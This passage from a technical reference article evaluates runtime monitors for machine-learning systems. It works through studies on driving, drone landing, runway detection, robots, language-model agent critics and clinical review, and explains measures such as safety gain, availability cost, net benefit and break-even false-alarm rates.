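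The availability costs differ so much because an emergency stop ends the run. A false alarm on one image adds one image to the first count but all the remaining steps to the second. An alarm on a harmless detector error also stops the car, although it is a success in the first count. An availability cost of 0.8 means the monitored car moved for an average of at most a fifth of the run, or 44 steps.

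The lower share of accidents prevented suggests that the monitor's misses were concentrated in certain runs, because the simulated car stops instantly and a single alarm before the collision should have prevented it. But this part of the result is based on only eight accidents (15% of the 53 unmonitored runs), of which the monitor prevented about four. All the runs were also variations of one scenario.

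### Rejecting a safe landing site

In the third test, a drone has to make an emergency landing in a city. A network labels every pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the system picks out circular landing sites that seem free of roads, buildings and cars. The monitor rechecks each site at full resolution and rejects any site where it finds something forbidden. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

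Guerin and colleagues used 70 images and five altered versions of each. When they counted unsafe sites that the monitor rejected, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard 0.195. When they scored the site where the drone would finally land, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212. They did not calculate an availability cost, because safety is the only purpose of an emergency landing.

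Part of the fall from 0.805 to 0.108 is due to a change of scale. The first pair of numbers adds up to 1, so 0.805 is the detection rate for unsafe sites. The second pair adds up to 0.320, so 0.108 means the monitor removed 34% of the hazard. On a common scale, the drop is from 81% to 34%, which is still large.

The rest of the drop occurs because the first score does not count false alarms. If the monitor wrongly rejects a safe field, the drone may have to land somewhere worse or come down by parachute on the road below. A monitor that rejects every site has a perfect detection rate, but it always sends the drone down by parachute.

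*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) had already compared monitors on the same images. The more cautious monitor also rejects a site if the network's output leaves it unclear whether some pixel belongs to a safe or a dangerous category.

| Images | Monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
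| Unaltered | standard | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Unaltered | cautious | 89.6% | 18.7% | 0.122 |
| Shifted pixels | standard | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | cautious | 80.8% | 25.4% | 0.053 |
| Altered brightness | standard | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Altered brightness | cautious | 93.0% | 25.1% | 0.164 |

With shifted pixels, the cautious monitor catches more unsafe sites but has less than half the other monitor's safety gain. Its caution helps with altered brightness. Each row covers only 70 images, so the difference of 0.022 on unaltered images amounts to one or two landings that change from safe to unsafe, and the difference of 0.081 with shifted pixels to about six.

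Safety gain also doesn't account for how long the monitor takes. On unaltered images, adding Monte Carlo dropout to the standard monitor raised the safety gain from 0.144 to 0.148 but increased the average monitoring time from about 2 seconds to 35, which may be too long for a drone in an emergency.

### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They combined three kinds of monitor:

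- The flight monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle lie within the range for which the designers built the system.
- The image monitor checks whether brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges lie within their usual range in the training images.
- The network monitor checks whether the network's internal values for a detected runway resemble those for correct detections in training.

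The combined system rejects an image if any of the three raises an alarm. Dario and colleagues tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or detected one that wasn't there. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
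|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Flight | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors remove 48% of the failures and lower availability by about 0.3. The system rejects 41% of all images, and rejecting the same share at random would remove 41% of the failures, only 7 percentage points fewer. The network monitor accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the other two lowers the error rate among accepted images by only 0.4 percentage points, while reducing the share of images accepted from 89% to 59%.

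The three monitors together produce a safety gain of 0.097, while their separate gains sum to 0.127. Dario and colleagues consider these figures close and argue that the monitors therefore complement one another. Three unrelated monitors with the same detection rates would catch about 51% of the failures, slightly more than these three caught. The results therefore show that the monitors do not all catch the same failures, but not that each covers a gap left by the others.

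A second experiment used test images altered with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness, each at three levels of severity. The flight monitor could not react to these changes because the aircraft's position and angle stayed the same. Each table cell for the other two monitors gives the safety gain, then the availability cost. The residual hazard is the hazard without a monitor minus the safety gain.

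| Alteration (severity) | Hazard without monitor | Image monitor | Network monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (3) | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.090 |
| Frosted blur (2) | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.108 |
| Gaussian noise (1) | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise (3) | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.085 |

The image monitor has no residual hazard under Gaussian noise because it rejects practically every image. Its availability cost falls from 0.679 to 0.184 as the noise gets worse, but only because the network makes fewer correct predictions for the monitor to reject. Availability costs are therefore not comparable between conditions with different error rates. By contrast, the monitor catches only 16% of the failures under frosted blur, because the blur hardly affects the four properties that the monitor checks.

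Under the heaviest noise, the network monitor rejects 6% of the failures and 46% of the correct predictions, which is much worse than random. A likely reason is that it checks only detected runways, so it has nothing to check when the network finds none.

Dario and colleagues consider the image monitor's high rejection rate acceptable because the conditions that cause it are rare. Their system is also intended only for clear daylight, so its designers might not count rejecting an image of fog as lost availability. But they conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Their experiment scores each image separately and does not simulate a landing, so the three measures are again scaled detection, miss and false-alarm rates. An availability cost of 0.311 does not measure how many landings a pilot would have to abort.

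### Choosing the returns

The scores depend on judgements about harm. In the drone study, Guerin and colleagues scored a landing site of grass as 1, a site covered by trees as 0.5 and any site with a piece of road as 0. By the same formula, a site filled with people would score 0.83, because they assumed that a drone on a parachute does little harm. Someone who rejects that assumption would rank the sites, and possibly the monitors, differently. Usefully, the method makes such assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

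A narrower definition of harm can change the residual hazard by orders of magnitude. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, scored several monitors of an object detector on real driving images. They first counted every missed object as a failure, and then only missed cars in the area directly ahead. For a monitor that raises alarms at random, the residual hazard fell from 0.194 to 0.002. Its availability cost rose from 0.236 to 0.431 because alarms on misses now considered harmless counted as false.

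Salvi and colleagues' comparison between monitors is less reliable. All the monitors watched the same detector, so safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for each. When every missed object counts, the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475, so at least some of the published values must be wrong. They also conclude that their monitor protects against dangerous misses while reducing availability only slightly. However, its reported safety gain for dangerous misses is zero, which a monitor that never raises an alarm would match without reducing availability at all.

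The simulated car in the pedestrian test stops instantly and has no traffic behind it, so its safety return counts only collisions with the pedestrian. On a real road, stopping for a false alarm could cause a crash. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a simulator may lack threats that occur in reality, but that recorded images also cover only some of the possible threats. They cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on separate images had missed.

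### A better driver with a less useful monitor

The results also hold only for the model the monitor was tested with. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested the same monitor with five versions of a neural network that drives a simulated car, saved at successive stages of training. The monitor detects obstacles from laser measurements and triggers emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 test trips without the monitor, and the researchers then replayed the same trips with it. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

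| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drives more safely by itself, but in heavier traffic the car with the monitor crashes 18% more often than before. With further training, the network learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. The safety gain there fell from 0.52 to 0.31 crashes per kilometre, while the residual hazard, which is the crash rate with the monitor, rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

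Assuming that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes would underestimate the new crash rate by an average of 39% across four levels of traffic. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. They say their result shows that the problem can occur, not how common it is, because even the best version of their car crashed about once every two to three kilometres without the monitor. Their simulation also let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so false alarms could not cause accidents.

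## When acting on an alarm costs less than ignoring it

Safety gain and availability cost show what a monitor adds and what it takes away, but not how much of one is worth how much of the other. To choose between monitors, an operator needs an exchange rate. Let r be the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. A monitor's total cost, counted in false alarms, is then

cost = false alarms + r × misses

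Monitor A can catch 300 of the 500 failures without a false alarm, and the 200 it misses cost 200r. Its other 9,700 predictions contain 47.5 correct ones for every failure, so lowering the threshold reduces the total cost only if r is above 47.5. Flagging everything is then the best option, at a cost of 9,500. Monitor B's top group contains all 500 failures and 3,800 correct predictions, or 7.6 for every failure, so flagging the whole group costs 3,800. If r is below 7.6, switching Monitor B off and accepting all 500 failures costs less.

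| False alarms per miss (r) | Monitor A, best threshold | Monitor B, best threshold | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 2,500 (switched off) | 2,500 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| 19 | 3,800 | 3,800 | 9,500 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 3,800 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 9,500 (flags everything) | 3,800 | 50,000 |

Monitor A is cheaper when r is below 19, and Monitor B is cheaper when it is above.

The two monitors tie at r = 19 because there are 19 correct predictions for every failure. At that value, the cost depends only on the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the maximum of this difference is 0.6 for both monitors. Some evaluators choose thresholds by maximising this difference, known as the Youden index. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* advises against this because it implicitly bases the exchange rate on the prevalence instead of the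 harm of each mistake.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain for doctors. In the notation used here,

net benefit = πd − (1 − π)f × p_t / (1 − p_t)

where π is the failure prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The threshold probability p_t is the lowest probability of failure at which acting is worthwhile. The odds at that threshold, p_t / (1 − p_t), equal 1/r, so a threshold of 5% means that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In plain classification, net benefit is therefore the safety gain minus the availability cost divided by r.

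Net benefit is measured in detected failures per prediction. At a threshold of 5%, Monitors A and B both have a net benefit of 0.03, equivalent to catching 300 failures in 10,000 predictions with no false alarms. Raising no alarms has a net benefit of zero. For a given r, net benefit ranks monitors in the same order as expected cost, because it is the reduction in expected cost compared with having no monitor, expressed in misses per prediction.

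Nobody knows r exactly, but Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who can't say whether a 40% risk is high or low can't use the prediction to make a decision anyway. They also recommend plotting a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds next to the results of acting on every case and on none. In their invented example about prostate cancer, a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, using the prediction model is as good as avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer.

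A rough range for the exchange rate r can be enough to choose a monitor. For a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* reports that clinicians from several countries settled on thresholds between 5% and 40%, which correspond to values of r from 19 down to 1.5. Anyone whose r lies in that range could choose Monitor A without deciding on an exact value.

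Miscalibrated scores also reduce net benefit, because the decision compares a predicted probability with p_t. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a model's predictions are all divided by ten, so a patient with a 40% risk hears that it is 4% and declines the biopsy.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

A monitor is worth using if its net benefit is above zero, which means that its false-alarm rate must be below

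f* = (π / (1 − π)) × d × r

The monitor from the first example raises 350 true alarms and 650 false ones, so acting on its alarms is better than ignoring them if a missed error is more than 650 / 350 ≈ 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Most medical errors would easily exceed this break-even point.

The condition is much harder to meet when an alarm does little to reduce the harm of a failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this reduction for robots by testing what would have happened under different responses.

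### Restarting a robot from a saved state

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues simulated robots controlled by two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 (the π in this name is unrelated to the prevalence π). Of 1,562 runs on object-handling tasks, 262 failed. During each run, the researchers saved the complete state of the robot, its surroundings and its control model every 8 or 10 steps. They restarted the simulation 128,340 times from 10,083 of these states.

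After a restart, the robot either carried on as before or first went through a fixed recovery routine, in which it held still, lowered and opened its gripper if necessary, and pulled back before resuming the task. Small random disturbances to the arm made the restarts differ, so the share that succeeded was an estimate of the chance of success from that state.

A state counts as recoverable if any available response has at least a 50% chance of completing the task in the remaining time. The estimate is cautious, so a state doesn't qualify if exactly half of its restarts succeed. The last recoverable state in a run is the run's recoverability horizon.

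OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 runs on a version of the tasks with added disturbances. When the robot could only carry on, 14 of these runs had a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 44 of 220. When the recovery routine was also available, 34 runs had a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 64. Whether a situation is recoverable can therefore depend on which responses are available.

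The routine did not always help. Compared with carrying on, it reduced the number of failed runs with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 (of 51) and from 51 to 41 (of 87) in two experiments with a deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT.

When the only response was to carry on, every real monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the runs that had both an alarm and a horizon. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems, because the horizon often comes early. An alarm at a random time would also have come after the horizon in about 73% of the recoverable failures with OpenVLA-OFT.

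### Working out the 1.01%

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated whether it would be worthwhile to stop the robot at an alarm, reset the scene and start again. They set the penalty for one reset to 1 and chose the penalty per step, c, so that the steps in a typical successful run add up to a penalty of 0.1. The robot keeps trying until it completes the task.

In this set-up, a robot that fails needs a reset whether or not the monitor notices, so an alarm saves only the remaining running time:

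saving per detected failure = c × (length of a failed run − step of the alarm)

A false alarm wastes a reset and requires a new attempt, although it also cuts short the current run:

loss per false alarm = 1 + C − c × (steps the run still needed)

C is the expected cost of completing a task without a monitor, and r is the saving divided by the loss. The formula for the break-even rate uses r. The table gives the figures for a monitor that measures how long the robot's hand has barely moved.

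| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prevalence | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Detection rate | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average alarm in failed runs | step 133 | step 129 |
| Saving per detected failure | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Loss per false alarm | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Achieved false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a typical successful run takes 97 steps, so each step costs 0.1 / 97 = 0.00103. A failed run lasts 220 steps and the average alarm comes at step 133, which saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. A false alarm costs a reset (1) and a new attempt (0.297), minus 0.056 for the 54 steps that the stopped run still needed. The ratio r is 0.090 / 1.24 = 0.072, and

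f* = (0.137 / 0.863) × 0.879 × 0.072 = 1.01%

One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures, and the monitor would need a precision of 93% to break even. Its precision was about 66%, which many evaluators would consider good. Using it added 0.084 resets per completed task (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139), a 28% increase over having no monitor.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

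### 61 of 75 against 0 of 15

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues next tested whether an engineer could have spotted the problem from the usual measures. They paired five real monitors with up to four sets of runs each, which gave 15 combinations. They tested each combination on three versions of AUROC, on AUCPDT and on whether alarms came before the recoverability horizon. A combination passed a test if its 95% interval was entirely on the good side of a reference value. The combinations passed 61 of these 75 tests, but none of the 15 passed when the test was whether stopping at an alarm cost less than never stopping.

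Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that these counts are not independent evidence, because the measures are related and the sets of runs overlap. The cost test is possible to pass, since an artificial monitor given the true outcomes passed it on all four sets.

Other controls show how detection measures can mislead. Every failed run timed out at step 220, while successful runs ended earlier, so a score that measured only the run's length had an AUROC of 1.000 on every test. When the comparison covered only an early part of each run, the AUROC of the movement monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

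Beating random alarms was also a weak test. Five of the 15 combinations cost less than random alarms at the same rate, but so did a deliberately reversed version of the movement monitor on all four sets. A rule that used no sensors and stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168 cost only 0.004 more than no monitor and far less than the movement monitor.

One monitor, based on the robot model's internal representations, ranked failures well, but the threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave 26.5% on new runs, and the extra cost was 0.50 resets per task. Another monitor measured how much π0.5's planned movements varied when it planned the same step repeatedly. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.3%, but its estimated cost was still 0.024 higher than that of using no monitor.

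Changing the response to an alarm helped more than changing the threshold. When an alarm triggered the recovery routine instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, because a false alarm no longer discarded a good run. Still, none of the monitors was clearly better than using no monitor on the two main sets. With thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on the test runs.

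### How far the robot result reaches

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a failure does no damage. All the failures were timeouts in a simulator, and the researchers chose the costs themselves. By their formula, using the movement monitor with OpenVLA-OFT would break even if each failure did damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets and an alarm prevented that damage. The damage from breaking a glass or injuring someone could easily exceed that.

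A reset also cost ten times as much as a typical successful run. The monitor was still not worth using when a reset cost only twice as much as a run. Assuming its alarms stayed the same, it would be worth using if a reset cost less than about 0.8 times as much as a run. A reset cost that low is plausible for software that can restart at the press of a button, but less so for a robot that needs someone to rearrange its workspace.

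A monitor helped in some cases where failures were common. With the weakened OpenVLA-OFT, using the monitor based on internal representations was better than using no monitor in three of six evaluations. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per task, on a set where 34% of runs failed. This doesn't contradict the 0 of 15 result, because those tests used more cautious intervals that allow for similarities between runs of the same basic task.

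When more runs fail, the break-even rate rises by less than the factor π / (1 − π) suggests. On the set where 58% of runs failed, this factor was almost nine times as high as for the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, but the limit for a perfect detector was only about three times as high, at roughly 10%. The replacement attempt after a false alarm is likely to fail, so each false alarm does more harm.

The experiments covered two robot models, one recovery routine and ten basic tasks. They are good evidence that a monitor with excellent detection scores can make a system worse, but the 2% to 3% limit applies only to these costs and robots.

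### Language-model agents that lose right answers

In the robot study, a false alarm at worst wasted a run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that acting on an alarm can also turn a language-model agent's success into a failure. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict, at each step, whether an agent would fail its task. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks outside its training data, but that figure pools 1,372 samples from only 21 tasks, so part of it may reflect task difficulty.

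When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or kept it and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues tried both responses, with and without calibrating the critic. The table compares the success rate without the critic to the highest rate among the four versions with it. HotPotQA questions require several pieces of information, and ALFWorld contains simulated household tasks.

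| Agent | HotPotQA: without / with critic | ALFWorld: without / with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% / 54.7% | 5.8% / 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% / 70.3% | 14.7% / 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% / 38.5% | 16.1% / 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, the critic helped none of the agents, and MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points. On ALFWorld, where the agents usually fail, all three gained slightly, but only Qwen's gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

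Two rates explain the difference. The recovery rate u is the share of failing runs that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate v is the share of successful runs that it turns into failures. With failure prevalence π,

change in success rate = πu − (1 − π)v

The intervention therefore helps only if the failure rate π is above v / (u + v). In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen failed 42 without the critic. The interventions rescued 7 of these failures and spoiled 11 of the 58 successes, so u was 17%, v was 19% and the break-even failure rate was 53%. The actual failure rate was 42%, and the interventions lowered the agent's success rate by four points.

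This rule is arithmetic, so it always agrees with the runs that supplied the rates. Using a small trial to predict a larger one is a better test. From 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%, which gives a break-even prevalence of 82%. About 89% of runs failed, so they predicted a gain, and the test on 202 tasks confirmed it. The disruption rate was very uncertain, however, because the agent completed only about five of the 50 tasks without help.

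Their pooled counts for the other two benchmarks are unsuitable for such predictions. The counts for Qwen are 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which would mean a net gain, but its success rate fell on both benchmarks.

In every run that failed because of the critic, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. When asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the right answer at once. The critic then intervened, and Qwen began searching, which triggered another intervention. Qwen ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

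A better critic would have helped only a little. In one experiment, Qwen succeeded in 51% of HotPotQA runs with the critic and in 49% when interventions were made at the same rate without using the critic's predictions. A perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised the three agents' success rates by 4 to 8 percentage points. Choosing perfectly between two complete runs would have raised them by 7 to 11 points, because it never interrupts a run that is going well.

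### The probability of failure and the benefit of intervening

Failure probability describes what happens if nobody acts. The decision also depends on what happens if somebody does:

benefit of intervening = expected value if you intervene − expected value if you don't

Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because only then does it prevent more harm than it causes. If the drug prevents 20% of heart attacks, the threshold falls to 5%. A patient with a 7% risk would therefore benefit on balance in the second case but not in the first.

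Changing the threshold is enough if the drug works equally well for everyone, but not if the intervention works for some cases and not for others with the same risk. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often this happens to language-model agents on ALFWorld. They replayed a run to a chosen step and tried three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. They scored a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, with small deductions for handing over and for each step.

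Among cases with a predicted failure probability above 0.7, handing over to the expert was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Quitting was best when even the expert could not make the task worthwhile, for example because the agent had done something irreversible. The two groups were mixed across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them.

Better calibration can leave decisions no better. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's own confidence with a strictly increasing function, which reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. After they chose new thresholds, regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best action, was still 0.318. Calibration is still useful for setting a threshold from costs alone.

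Training the predictor on the value of handing over, instead of on failures, reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094 with the same inputs, type of model and method for choosing thresholds. Collecting the training data for the value of handing over took about twice as long, because the researchers had to run both the agent and the expert from each saved point.

In a test on 300 new tasks, a stronger language model replaced the expert program. The system that used failure scores handed over 48% of tasks and completed 37%, while one trained on the results of intervening handed over 35% and completed 45%. But on Zhang and colleagues' scale, the second system's average value was 0.020, barely above the −0.010 for quitting every task after one step. The advantage was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer.

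### When the alarm calls a human

For most classifiers in this reference, an alarm sends a prediction to a person. The trade-off between acting on an alarm and ignoring it therefore differs in several ways from the trade-off for a system that moves a robot or carries out a long task.

If the person always finds the right answer, the probability of failure is enough to decide when to call them. Zhang and colleagues show this for reasoning questions with a helper that is never wrong. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −0.5, and calling the helper subtracts 0.1. If p is the probability of failure, continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p on average and calling the helper is worth 0.9, so calling is better whenever p is above 1/15. This is Chow's rule again, with a rejection cost of 0.1 and an error cost of 1.5.

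Reviewers miss errors, and cases that are hard for the classifier may be hard for them too. Suppose two scans each have a 20% chance of being misclassified, and the harm from an accepted error is ten times the burden of a review. The first scan is clear, and a doctor would correct 90% of the errors, so the expected benefit of reviewing it is 0.20 × 0.90 × 10 = 1.8 times the burden. The second is so blurred that a doctor would correct only 10%, so the expected benefit is 0.2 times the burden, and the patient probably needs a new scan. A calibrated failure score is 0.2 for both scans, even though only the first is worth reviewing.

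Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as the interrupted agents did. A doctor who looks at the scan independently should do this less often, but the size of the effect has to be measured. The robots' very low break-even rates are less relevant. A missed tumour does far more harm than a timeout, and a false alarm usually leaves a correct diagnosis unchanged, so r is likely to be well above 1.

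A hospital could measure the benefit directly by sending a random half of the flagged scans to a doctor and accepting the classifier's answer for the rest. For treatments tested in randomised trials, *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* defines net benefit as

net benefit = fall in the event rate − share treated × T

where T is the harm of one treatment relative to the harm of one event. Here the event is an error that reaches a patient, and the treatment is a review.

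The monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 scans, 350 of them misclassified. If one error is as bad as 20 reviews, T is 0.05. If the doctors corrected every flagged error and introduced none, the net benefit of reviewing all flagged scans would be 0.035 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.030. If the trial instead shows that they correct 80% of the 350 errors and introduce errors in 2% of the 650 correct diagnoses, the number of errors falls by 280 − 13 = 267, and the net benefit is 0.0267 − 0.005 = 0.022. The monitor is still well worth using, but its net benefit is more than a quarter lower than it appeared, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same.
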